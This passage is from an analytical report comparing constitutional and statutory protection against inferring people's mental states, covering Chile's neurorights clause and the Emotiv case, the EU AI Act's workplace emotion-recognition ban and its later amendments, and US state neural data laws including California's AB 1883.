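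Chatbots are even harder to classify. Suppose a user writes that she has had an awful day, and the chatbot replies more gently. Horiuchi excludes ordinary changes of wording from the closed-loop prohibition, but his first element includes an "adaptive state". The developer might therefore owe her at least the Tier 1 duties if it configured the chatbot to detect and respond to sadness, but might owe her nothing for the same reply if it had only trained a general model to be kind. Neither the user nor a regulator could easily tell which the developer had done.

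### Defining the use

Legislators could also leave mental states and their sources undefined and restrict how people use the results. José Muñoz, who wanted an absolute right to freedom of thought, makes this case for brain data in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). He is concerned about basic research, because definitions that differ between states make it hard for laboratories to collect and share recordings. A use-based rule could let a sleep laboratory record EEG and still stop an employer from using EEG to score staff.

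Muñoz draws on the Emotiv case, in which he helped argue Girardi's side. Girardi had chosen a free licence that gave him no access to his own recordings. The company could keep them even after he closed his account, and could share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. These complaints are about what the company did with the data, and they would be just as serious if it had treated his diary that way.

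Rules based on use also suit systems that don't retain their inferences. In a statement published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the European Group on Ethics describes systems that may infer a mental state, adapt to it and influence the person in a continuous loop. If such a system discards each estimate after a second, a right to delete data doesn't help the person, but a ban on manipulation still applies. Horiuchi calls the argument for regulating only activities the most serious alternative to his own, and would let such rules prevail wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly.

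He replies that harm can begin before anyone uses a score. A file that labels someone emotionally unstable can pass through several companies before an employer sees it, and by then nobody may know how the label arose. A rule that applies only from the hiring decision onward gives that person no right to correct the file earlier. The person may also never find out that the score influenced the decision. Use-based rules also do little for people who censor themselves because they expect to be watched.

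Lists of uses can also become outdated. A law that covered only hiring, lending and insurance would miss a landlord who scores prospective tenants. The GDPR avoids this by referring to decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects. But that phrase is as open as "personal data", so courts must also work out what it includes.

### Wording for a constitution and wording for a statute

Germany's constitution contains technical detail that is difficult to change. A 1998 amendment to Article 13, which protects the home, allowed investigators of serious crimes to use "acoustic" surveillance, meaning hidden microphones. Another paragraph, on preventing urgent dangers, refers to technical means of surveillance in general. Allowing investigators to hide cameras in a suspect's home to solve a past crime would require another amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament.

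The narrow word there limits what the state may do, so if it goes out of date, the state can do less and residents keep their protection. The American neural data laws use narrow words to define the protection itself, so people lose protection when those words go out of date. This suggests that a constitution can safely describe exceptions in narrow terms but should describe what it protects without tying it to a technique.

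By that standard, "neural data", "central or peripheral nervous system" and "biometric data" belong in statutes, where a simple majority can extend them. Chile's term "brain activity" lasts better than these but is still tied to one organ, and the country's protection of psychological integrity would probably last longer. All of Horiuchi's scheme also needs a statute, or a regulator's guidance under one, because its tiers depend on thresholds that nobody has tested. Lists of emotions need the same, because legislators will keep arguing about whether to include boredom, fatigue and instability.

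A constitutional clause could explicitly protect mental privacy, including from inferences drawn "by any technical means". This wording would cover inferences from headsets, posts and future technologies. It would also cover Maria's meeting notes, so the clause would have to let the legislature set conditions and exceptions.

A narrower clause could be firmer. It might forbid the state to infer anyone's political or religious beliefs by technical means, in line with the absolute protection that Muñoz wants for such thoughts. Legislators and courts have worked with the words "political" and "religious" for centuries, and the 1981 treaty already singled out data that reveal these beliefs. The clause would name no device or kind of data. It would leave out emotions, which are the hardest to define, and private companies, whose many legitimate uses would need exceptions. Judges would still have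 to distinguish inferring a belief from reading one that somebody has openly stated, as when a civil servant asks a chatbot to summarise letters of protest, but that distinction does not depend on the technology.

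## What constitutional protection has achieved in Chile and elsewhere

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its national constitution. The clause has been in force for five years, long enough to ask what it has changed.

### How five rights became one paragraph

The senators' motion of October 2020 listed five rights, but the text they proposed named none of them. According to the record kept by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, the text would have barred any "authority or individual" from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without due consent. Only a statute could have set the conditions for consent or limited the right.

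Judges could have applied that ban to a company immediately, because it covered individuals as well as authorities. It would have done less to restrict inference, because software that estimates an applicant's mood from her voice does not obviously increase, diminish or disturb anything.

The Senate approved the motion in principle that December. Senator José Miguel Insulza had abstained, but changed his vote when Huenchumilla, who had similar doubts, decided to support it. Huenchumilla asked the committee to hear professors of constitutional law because the lawyer it had consulted specialised in litigation. The committee's attendance list for the next stage includes one such professor, Eduardo Aldunate.

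Three competing amendments followed in January 2021. President Sebastián Piñera proposed a single sentence requiring scientific and technological progress to serve people and respect their life and integrity, with no mention of the brain. Senator Juan Antonio Coloma wanted to protect people's identity and freedom from changes caused by medical interventions. Only Girardi's amendment dealt with reading the brain. It would have restricted access to neural activity and added "mental intimacy" and neural data to the constitution's article on privacy.

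Andrés Couve, the science minister and a neuroscientist, worked out a compromise with the senators' advisers. It kept the president's principle and required the legislature to regulate how people may use technology on others, with special care for brain activity and the information that comes from it. This was a mixed result for protection against inference. The new text mentioned information, which the 2020 draft had not, but it dropped both the consent requirement and the ban that applied to individuals, and its only specific instruction was to the legislature.

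The Senate passed the compromise in April 2021 by 39 votes to 0, and the Chamber of Deputies later passed it by 143 to 0 with one abstention. The amendment, Law 21.383, appeared in the official gazette on 25 October 2021.

Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, worry that this near-unanimity may hide a lack of real analysis. They also complain that the idea lacked solid academic debate, though there was at least some. In *¿Cómo avanzar en los nuevos Neuroderechos y en su regulación?* (Barcia Lehmann, Bedecarratz Scholz et al., 2021), eleven legal scholars commented on the amendment and its companion bill while Congress was still considering them.

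A short principle also gives people little to oppose. Senator Alejandro Navarro voted for the amendment but reminded colleagues of his own bill, introduced in 2011, to stop employers from using genetic tests against workers. The Senate took three and a half years to pass it, and it had been in a Chamber committee ever since. The bill addressed a problem much like mental-state inference at work, because genetic tests can predict an illness that a worker does not yet have. It also restricted what employers could do, which may be why it stalled.

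### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi tested the clause himself after leaving the Senate. He bought an Insight, an EEG headset, from Emotiv's website, created an account, accepted the terms and installed the software. Under the free licence he chose, his recordings went to Emotiv's cloud.

He then filed a constitutional petition asking for an order making Emotiv change its privacy policy, a ban on selling the headset in Chile until it did, and the immediate deletion of his data. He argued that others might hack the recordings, use them for surveillance or sell them without permission.

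Emotiv replied that the headset was not a medical device and that its terms were detailed. It said it had asked for express consent, which users could withdraw at any time, and that Girardi had not proved any actual harm. It also said that the data it kept for scientific and historical purposes were anonymised, encrypted and stored apart from other information, and argued that such data were statistics, which privacy law does not cover.

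The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the petition. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that Emotiv had violated the constitutional rights to physical and psychological integrity and to privacy. It relied heavily on Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on scientific research involving human beings, which requires detailed informed consent. By that standard, a customer who accepts a headset's general terms has not agreed to become a research subject. The judges also objected that the health authority had never assessed the product.

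The Court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the customs service and the Instituto de Salud Pública (ISP), Chile's public health authority, to use their powers to make sure that the headset's sale and the handling of its data complied with the law, but it did not ban the headset.

The second part of the order achieved little. The Court had criticised the lack of an assessment. In 2024 the ISP assessed the headset and concluded that it was not a medical device, Stanford Law School reports. Under Chile's rules, that classification depended on whether the maker intended the product for diagnosis or treatment, and Emotiv sold it for research and personal use. The ISP therefore had no ordinary power over it.

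The deletion order also helped only one person, because under Chile's Civil Code a judgment binds only the parties to the case. Other users can cite the ruling, but each must file a separate petition, normally within thirty days of the violation or of learning about it, which leaves little time to find a lawyer.

### Did the clause make the difference?

Stanford Law School's article calls the deletion order a real remedy and evidence that Chile's neurorights language is more than symbolic. Belisario and colleagues reply that the new paragraph was redundant. They list what Chilean law already contained:

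- The constitution protected physical and psychological integrity and privacy, and since 2018 it had also protected personal data.
- Law 19.628, from 1999, gave people rights to access, correct and delete personal data, with extra protection for sensitive data.
- Law 20.120, from 2006, required informed consent for research on human beings.
- Law 20.584, from 2012, required informed consent in health care.

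Without the 2021 amendment, Girardi could still have relied on both rights that the Court found Emotiv had violated. The research statute would still have applied, he could have filed the same fast petition, and the 1999 law already provided for deletion. The critics are probably right that he could have won without the amendment.

It is harder to tell whether he would have won without the clause. Judges may take a complaint about brain data more seriously when the constitution mentions brain activity. But the Court of Appeals rejected the petition with the same clause in force, so the clause did not dictate the result. One case is not enough to separate the clause's influence from the judges' own views.

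The critics' argument also supports constitutional protection more than it first appears. Much of the older law on their list is constitutional, and the petition Girardi used exists only for constitutional rights. Without it he would have had to sue under the 1999 statute, which had no specialised regulator to enforce it. The case suggests that a broad constitutional right to privacy, with a quick way to reach a court, may give most of the protection that a clause about the brain can, but it does not show that a statute alone would have been enough.

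The case did not test whether the constitutional clause can override a statute, because no Chilean statute had authorised what Emotiv did. That would be tested if Congress passed a law letting employers or the police use brain data and someone challenged it. According to the article from Stanford Law School, the clause gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status, which could be decisive in such a case.

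Belisario and colleagues also criticise the Court's reasoning. The Court did not decide whether brain recordings are personal data or, if so, sensitive data. It applied the research statute although the dispute looked like a matter for data protection law, and it did not explain why the latter was inadequate. Nor did it identify the legal basis for sending the headset to the ISP. These faults are serious because a lawyer who wants to use the ruling for another client needs to know which rule the Court applied.

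They also criticize Girardi, describing his petition as a "mise en scène" meant to lend legitimacy to the bill then in Congress. In their view, he was a doctor and former senator who chose to buy a sophisticated product, so he was not a vulnerable consumer and had accepted the risk.

The objection that Girardi accepted the risk is too broad, because it would apply to every customer who accepts a company's terms, and most understand those terms less well than he did. The staging is not a good objection either, since campaigners often arrange test cases and courts decide them on their merits. But it does limit what the case can show, because few people who want to challenge a score have a former senator's expert advisers.

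Belisario and colleagues conclude that neurorights in Chile have served more as a political tool than as legal protection. Apart from the deletion order, nobody has pointed to anything a company or public body in Chile had to do differently because of the clause. The ruling did attract publicity, leading to a conference in Italy within three months and then to a special issue of an Italian law journal with contributions from twelve academics. That is weaker evidence for their conclusion, because a measure can be good publicity and still protect people.

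Critics also object to protecting the brain itself. The Chilean scholar Pablo López Silva argues that it is a mistake to attribute emotions and freedom to a brain, because they belong to a whole person. That is a further reason to prefer the older rights, which belong to the person.

### The unfinished statute

Senators introduced the implementing bill, number 13.828-19, together with the amendment in 2020. It would set a consent rule like the one for transplants and extend the 2006 research statute to neuroscience and neurotechnology. The Senate passed it and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

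According to Stanford Law School, the Chamber's science committee heard presentations on the bill in the week of 6 April 2026 and scheduled a session the following week with experts including Yuste. Belisario and colleagues had thought the Chamber unlikely to revive the bill, because the president had not renewed its "urgency", a procedure that obliges Congress to deal with a bill by a deadline. Their prediction now looks too pessimistic, although the bill was still in its second chamber five and a half years after its introduction.

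Some of the delay may be due to the bill's contents, since doctors and lawyers have warned that its consent rules could block treatment for patients who cannot consent. The clause also set no deadline for Congress and no consequence for failing to act.

Belisario and colleagues recommend technical guidelines rather than a constitutional rule or a statute. They particularly favor regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under temporary, easily revised rules while a regulator watches. But a sandbox needs a regulator with power over the product. The ISP's decision on the headset showed that Chile had no obvious one, and only a statute could have filled that gap.

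Chile has made more progress with general laws. In December 2024 it published a new data protection law that had spent seven years in Congress. The law creates a specialised agency and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It covers information about an identifiable person whether or not that information came from the brain, so a score based on someone's emails can fall under it. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in principle, with 128 votes in favour, a bill on AI and deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators (Cooperativa, *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA*, 2026). These measures seem more likely than the constitutional clause to determine what a Chilean employer may do with software that scores emotions.

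### Clauses and proposals elsewhere

Few places have followed Chile, and none has copied its wording exactly. The table lists the main constitutional texts and proposals.

| Place | What the text protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, proposed amendment 29/2023 | Mental integrity and algorithmic transparency, as provided by statute | In the Senate's constitution committee in 2025 |
| Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil | Mental integrity, as part of the provisions on science and technology | In force since December 2023 |
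| Mexico | Neurorights, in proposals by several legislators | Proposed |
| Geneva, Switzerland | Digital integrity | 94% of voters approved it in June 2023 |
| Neuchâtel, Switzerland | Digital integrity | 92% of voters approved it in November 2024 |

The Brazilian proposal has the same weakness as Chile's clause, because it leaves the content of the right to a later statute. The term "mental integrity" also fits inference as poorly in Brazil as in Europe. The reference to algorithmic transparency could be more useful, because a job applicant who could find out that a program had rated her emotionally unstable would at least know there was something to challenge. Brazil's courts have sometimes applied constitutional rights directly between private parties, as in a 2005 case about an association of composers that expelled a member without a proper hearing. A Brazilian amendment might therefore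 reach companies more easily than an American one.

The clause in Rio Grande do Sul can do much less. Since 2022 Brazil's federal constitution has given only the national Congress the power to legislate on personal data, and Congress also makes the country's employment law. The state can decide what its own universities and agencies do, but it has little power over a company that scores its staff.

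Geneva's article gives everyone a right to digital integrity, which includes protection from abusive processing of data about their digital lives, and rights to online security, to a life offline and to be forgotten. It does not mention brains or minds, but it could apply to a Geneva school that ran emotion-detection software on its pupils, whether the software used a headset, a camera or their essays. The article mainly binds the canton and its communes, because Swiss federal law governs how private companies handle personal data.

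Mexico shows that a constitutional protection can disappear quickly when a governing coalition has enough votes to amend the constitution. From 2014 the constitution guaranteed the independence of INAI, the national regulator for data protection and access to public information. INAI also published a non-binding charter of digital rights that included neurorights. In late 2024 the governing coalition amended the constitution to abolish INAI, and a government ministry took over its work in 2025. The constitutional right to data protection remained, but an independent body no longer enforced it.

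Other Latin American legislators have chosen ordinary statutes. The Argentine Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's bill, *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (2025), would protect mental privacy and cognitive liberty by regulating technology that records, decodes, interprets, stimulates or alters neural signals. Despite the broad names of these rights, the bill covers only neural signals, so it would not apply to scores based on text. In Costa Rica, the committee version of a neurorights bill, *24419 Dictamen* (2026), would punish violations with the penalties already in the country's data protection and biomedical research laws. This is quicker than designing new penalties, and existing authorities would already know how to impose them.

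### Do constitutional rights change what governments do?

One country with one leading case is a weak basis for judging constitutional rights in general. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, a 2016 article by the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, covers six political rights in 186 countries. Their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, adds more rights, survey experiments and case studies.

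Their basic method has three steps:

1. They recorded which rights each country's constitution contained in each year.
2. They matched this with yearly scores, based on human rights reports, for how far each government respected those rights in practice.
3. They tested whether practice was better where the constitution contained the right, once they had allowed for other differences between countries.

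The third step is the difficult one. A government that is already becoming more liberal may adopt a right, which makes the right look effective when it is not. A repressive government may adopt one to improve its image, which makes the right look useless or harmful. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to reduce these problems, but no method removes them completely, because countries do not adopt constitutions at random.

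They found that constitutional rights to form political parties and trade unions were associated with greater respect for those rights in practice, but that rights people exercise individually, such as freedom of speech, were not. In the book, they also found this association for freedom of religion. In a separate 2015 study, they found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture had reduced torture.

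Chilton and Versteeg explain the difference by who defends the right. A trade union has members, money and lawyers, and its existence depends on the right to organise, so it can sue, strike or campaign when a government breaks the constitution. Torture victims usually have no such organisation, and the public may not come to their aid. In an American survey experiment, about half of the respondents who saw no legal argument supported torture, and support was not significantly lower among those told that torture violated the constitution. Even organised groups do not always win, and Chilton and Versteeg call their rights "speed bumps", which slow a determined government without stopping it.

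Mental privacy looks like one of the weaker rights, because people hold it individually and seldom learn that anyone has violated it. Applicants rejected because a program misjudged them do not know each other and cannot form an association. Chile fits this pattern, since the politician who wrote the clause was also the one who enforced it.

But some kinds of inference would affect organised groups. Trade unions have reason to fight emotion scoring at work, and churches and political parties would have reason to defend a clause that forbade the state to infer people's religious or political beliefs. If Chilton and Versteeg are right, such a clause would be more likely to change government practice than a general right to mental privacy.

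We can conclude much less about companies from their findings. The scores they used measure what governments do, so a right could greatly change how employers and app makers behave without affecting the results. Enforcement also differs, because a court that orders a government to stop torturing people depends on that government to obey, while the state can enforce an order for a company to delete data. Emotiv was a foreign firm selling headsets, and no Chilean ministry had an obvious reason to protect it. A large domestic industry would have more influence.

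Hidden inference would also be hard to study in this way. Victims of torture and censorship can talk to journalists and human rights groups, and their accounts inform the reports researchers use to score countries. A government that secretly inferred its citizens' loyalty could keep a good score for years. Finally, the results are averages. A right may have a large effect in countries with independent courts and none elsewhere, and a study with few countries of each kind can miss this difference.

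### A constitutional right that reaches companies

California offers better evidence of how constitutional protection works against private parties. Its voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, and state courts later let people enforce it against private organisations. One early case concerned mental-state inference, although it involved no advanced technology.

Target made applicants for store security guard jobs answer 704 true-or-false questions, some of them about religion and sex. Psychologists hired by Target scored the answers, rated each applicant's emotional stability and other traits, and recommended whether to hire them. Sibi Soroka and other applicants sued. The trial judge refused to stop the testing, but in 1991 a California appeals court sided with the applicants. It held that California's constitutional right to privacy protected job applicants as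 well as employees, and that Target had not shown that the questions about religion and sex were related to the job.

The ruling lost its force as a precedent when the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the case, and Target settled in 1993 before the court could decide. A year later, in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, the same court rejected student athletes' challenge to compulsory drug tests. It confirmed that the right binds private bodies but made it harder to use. A claimant must show a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances and a serious invasion, and the other side can then justify the invasion by legitimate competing interests.

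The Target case is close to Horiuchi's example of an applicant whom software scores as emotionally unstable. The word "privacy", adopted in 1972, was enough for judges to consider a psychological score produced by a private employer, without having to ask whether the score came from the nervous system. But the level of protection depended on the test that judges chose, and that test changed within three years. The applicants also knew what Target was doing, because they had to fill in the questionnaire. Software that scores an applicant's old posts gives no such warning.

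California also needed detailed legislation to supplement the constitutional right to privacy that voters approved in 1972. Its general consumer privacy act, passed in 2018, gave people specific rights to see and delete the information that companies hold about them.

### Constitutions that change often

Versteeg and the political scientist Emily Zackin found in *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016) that most constitutions of democratic countries and American states are revised often. They dispute the usual assumption in the debate about entrenchment that constitutions are short and hard to change, like that of the United States. Brazil, for example, has amended its 1988 constitution more than 130 times, and Germany has amended its own more than 60 times since 1949.

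Versteeg and Zackin argue that the drafters of these constitutions wrote specific instructions, and updated them when circumstances changed, because they distrusted the judges and officials who would apply the text. The drafters did not expect to settle broad principles for centuries. By contrast, Chile's 2021 compromise stated a general principle and left nearly everything else to the legislature and the courts.

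If most constitutions are easy to revise, the choice between a constitution and a statute matters less than both sides assume. A faulty definition of neural data would be easier to correct in Brazil than in the United States, which weakens the argument that constitutional definitions become obsolete. It also weakens the argument that a constitution binds later majorities, because they could remove the protection as easily as correct it. Versteeg and Zackin explain why drafters choose easily revised constitutions, but they do not measure whether such constitutions protect people better.

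Some American states have already amended their constitutions in response to new technology. Voters in Missouri in 2014, Michigan in 2020 and Montana in 2022 added electronic data and communications to their constitutions' protection against unreasonable searches, by majorities of roughly 75%, 89% and 82%. Police in those states generally need a warrant to get the messages on a suspect's phone for analysis, whatever the software would infer from them. None of the three amendments applies to an employer or a platform that already holds the messages.

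## How well statutes have adapted and held

The EU's AI Act, an ordinary law, binds employers directly, unlike the American state amendments on electronic searches. Its ban on inferring people's emotions at work or in education has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The European ban on emotion inference

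The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required organisations to tell people when they used emotion recognition, but left most of them free to use it. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban two months later. The European Parliament voted for a broad ban in June 2023, and that December negotiators limited it to workplaces and education. Legislators improved the draft, but the ban began to apply nearly four years after the proposal.

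Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes only two exceptions to the ban, for medical and safety reasons. The Commission interprets both narrowly in its guidelines. A school may use a tool that assists an autistic pupil, for example, but an employer cannot use the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot scan its cashiers for nervousness to prevent theft.

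A system that watches a bus driver for tiredness needs no exception to the ban on using AI to infer emotions, because tiredness and pain count as physical states, not emotions. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, makes this distinction and says the ban exists because AI cannot reliably infer emotions and using it this way can lead to surveillance and discrimination.

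The argument about reliability may not last. If voice analysis became accurate, its makers could say the ban was no longer justified, and EU legislators could repeal it by the ordinary procedure. The argument about surveillance would then be stronger, because employers could learn more from accurate software.

The ban protects workers and pupils but not customers. On the Commission's reading, a call centre may use AI to detect anger in callers but not in its own staff.

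### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the ban. The best-documented case concerns Myndoor, an Italian start-up whose plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams estimates employees' stress from their chat messages. Employees chose whether to switch it on, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the system deleted the messages after analysing them. Employers could get only a weekly report on the whole workforce, and only if at least ten people used the plug-in.

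The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, inspected Myndoor in June 2025 after press coverage. In May 2026 it formally warned the company that giving employers its reports would probably break the law. It did not find that a violation had already happened, because only one client had received a report, and that client could not have worked out whose data were in it.

A minimum of ten people is weak protection. Suppose the report gives the average stress level on a ten-point scale, and the average falls from 4 to 3.5 in the week when one of eleven users leaves the firm. If the other ten users' scores did not change, the employer can subtract their total of 35 from the earlier total of 44 and learn that the person who left had scored 9. The Garante did not give this example, but it warned that future clients might be able to identify their employees.

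The Garante cited the AI Act's ban in its reasoning, although the Commission thinks the ban does not cover software that analyses text. The warning itself relied on the GDPR and Italian employment law, including the Workers' Statute of 1970. Article 8 of that statute forbids employers to investigate the political, religious or union opinions of workers or job applicants, or any facts irrelevant to their professional ability. In Italy, the job applicant whom software scored as emotionally unstable could rely on Article 8 unless the employer showed that stability was relevant to the job.

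Regulators used the GDPR against emotion scoring before the AI Act existed. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, then about €670,000, for running software that looked for signs of emotion in recorded customer calls. The bank used the results to decide whom to call back. It had not properly informed callers about this, and its own assessment had described the processing as high-risk.

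The AI Act's ban also needs national authorities to enforce it, and governments have been slow to set them up. Denmark was the first member state to pass an enforcement law, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025). But that law covers only the Act's prohibited practices, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). When the EU's transparency rules for AI began to apply in August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a supervisor to hear complaints about them.

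Denmark has at least started to enforce the bans. Its digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). In Italy, the decree setting out national authorities' powers under the AI Act was still a draft in late July 2026, when Garante Privacy (2026) gave its opinion on it. That probably helps explain why the Myndoor warning relied on older laws.

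### Eight months to change the AI Act

Outside workplaces and education, the AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of an omnibus, a package that amends several rules at once.

Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on 29 June, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

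The duties now start on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, explains that systems on the market by then may escape the duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell early. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030. A border agency that bought emotion recognition software in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the duties applied.

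One obligation did start on time, and since 2 August 2026 organisations that use emotion recognition have generally had to tell the people exposed to it. A bank can still score callers' anger without most of the safeguards, but it now legally has to tell them.

The omnibus also added protection by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators added these bans, which were not in the Commission's proposal, after users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), with the same maximum fine as the emotion ban (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

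Going from a scandal to a ban in force therefore took about eleven months, compared with nearly four years for emotion inference. EDRi calls the new bans rushed and says the AI Act already had a review procedure for adding prohibitions.

Legislators postponed safeguards and added bans in the same text, so a majority that can repair a law in eight months can weaken it just as quickly. The procedure is harder than passing a law in most national parliaments, since it needs approval from the European Parliament and from governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. That may have kept some safeguards from being weakened. For example, the Commission had wanted to stop requiring suppliers to register systems that they classify as not high-risk. EDRi reports that the requirement was kept, though suppliers now have to disclose less.

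Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following official technical standards, and supporters of the delay pointed out that those standards were not ready. EDRi replies that the Commission should have offered guidance and better funding for regulators instead, and that industry has now learned to attack rules after they are adopted but before they apply.

The omnibus fits that pattern. It did not change the emotion ban, which had applied for almost eighteen months, but it postponed duties that had not yet started. One case does not establish a rule, but it makes sense that a company would lobby harder against a cost it has not yet paid. Supporters of a new protection therefore have reason to ask for an early start date.

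### The pending GDPR amendment

The Commission's November 2025 package also included a proposal to amend the GDPR. In July 2026, DLA Piper described this proposal as still following its own legislative path. A draft that leaked shortly before publication would have limited the special protection for matters such as health and politics to data that reveal them directly. That would have removed the protection from most inferences, such as a party preference that software estimates from someone's comments about religion or sport. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal.

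The published version could still affect inferred data indirectly, because information would count as personal only for an organisation that can itself identify the person. Myndoor said in December 2025 that it had moved to anonymous identifiers it could not trace back to anyone. If so, its stress scores might not count as personal data for Myndoor under the new definition, even if a later recipient could identify the people scored. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition.

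This change could also narrow the emotion ban without anyone amending the AI Act. The Commission reads the ban as covering only biometric data, which the Act defines as a kind of personal data, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* explains. A supplier that analysed workers' faces but could not identify the workers might argue that it held no biometric data, though their employer could not argue this because it knows who they are. EDRi argues more generally that weakening the GDPR would weaken parts of the AI Act that borrow its terms.

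Two other proposed changes concern AI systems more directly. Developers could keep some sensitive data in training sets if removing it would take disproportionate effort. Companies could also more easily justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract, and an employer might use that argument to defend software that rejects applicants.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees data protection, which limits how far EU legislators can cut it. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, because it interfered too much with privacy and data protection. But the Charter does not set dates for detailed duties on AI suppliers, so it gave opponents of the omnibus little basis for challenging the delay.

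### Neural data laws in the American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so states have legislated one at a time. By the end of 2025, four had added neural data to existing privacy laws.

| Law | Signed | In effect | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, privacy act | April 2024 | August 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data |
| California, consumer privacy act | September 2024 | January 2025 | People can limit some uses of it |
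| Montana, genetic privacy act | May 2025 | October 2025 | Companies need express consent, and separate consent for some further uses |
| Connecticut, privacy act | June 2025 | July 2026 | Companies need consent to process neural data |
| California, AB 1883 | September 2026 | January 2027 | Employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect it |

These laws passed quickly. Colorado's took about seven months from introduction to taking effect, and California's legislature returned to the subject within two years, this time to regulate workplaces.

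The laws also differ in the protection they give, not only in their definitions. In Colorado, a headset maker needs a customer's permission before it processes her recordings. In California, it can process them until she tells it to limit their use, and she has that right only if the company uses them to infer things about her. In a state without such a law, she may have no specific protection. California's rule does have one advantage in focusing on inference, though it covers only a narrow kind of data.

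Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* notes that federal as well as state legislators are now interested in neurotechnology. No state appears to have announced an enforcement case about neural data. That is not very surprising, because the oldest state neural data law is little more than two years old and few people own a device that records brain signals. As a result, nobody has tested how these laws work against a company that resists.

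Public officials enforce these neural data rules, which may also keep the number of cases low. By contrast, Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, lets people sue for themselves and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a single case. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that each scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its employees more than $17 billion.

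The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery, however many scans a company had taken. Enforcement had cost businesses so much that they got the law weakened, but people kept their right to sue. Supporters of strong private enforcement can reasonably see this as a good result, because a company with thousands of workers still faces claims worth millions.

### California's workplace law

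The California Assembly approved the final text of AB 1883, the state's ban on emotion recognition and neural data tools at work, by 56 votes to 8, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

Trade unions pushed for the bill. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. He had vetoed several union-backed AI bills a year earlier. Chilton and Versteeg found that constitutional rights do better when organisations defend them, and the same seems to be true of statutes. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health provider Kaiser Permanente, welcomed the new laws. She had struggled with software that scored her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice.

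The final law is much narrower than the one its author first proposed. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces earlier versions, which would have:

- banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' religious beliefs, disability, veteran status or ancestry
- banned inferences about workers who take part in legally protected activity, such as union organising
- let employees sue over any violation
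- required the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce the law, where the final version only allows it.

Losing the ban on inferring religious beliefs matters most here because the ban would have applied no matter what data the employer used. An employer's software can still estimate a worker's religion from her messages without breaking AB 1883, though discrimination law limits how the employer may use the result.

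The enacted text also dropped a condition from the safety exception. An earlier version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions, according to the committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted text says that the ban does not prevent employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". A call centre could argue that it scores its staff for distress to keep them safe. The Commission's guidelines rule out much the same argument in Europe, but California has no equivalent guidance yet. The law also exempts some aircraft, defence and space work where federal rules or contracts require the monitoring.

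Penalties are low, at up to $500 for each violation. The text leaves unclear whether violations are counted by employee or by tool, a question that also caused much trouble in Illinois. A call centre that scored 200 people with one tool would owe at most $100,000 on the first reading and $500 on the second. Officials can also ask a court for punitive damages and an order to stop the practice, which may worry employers more.

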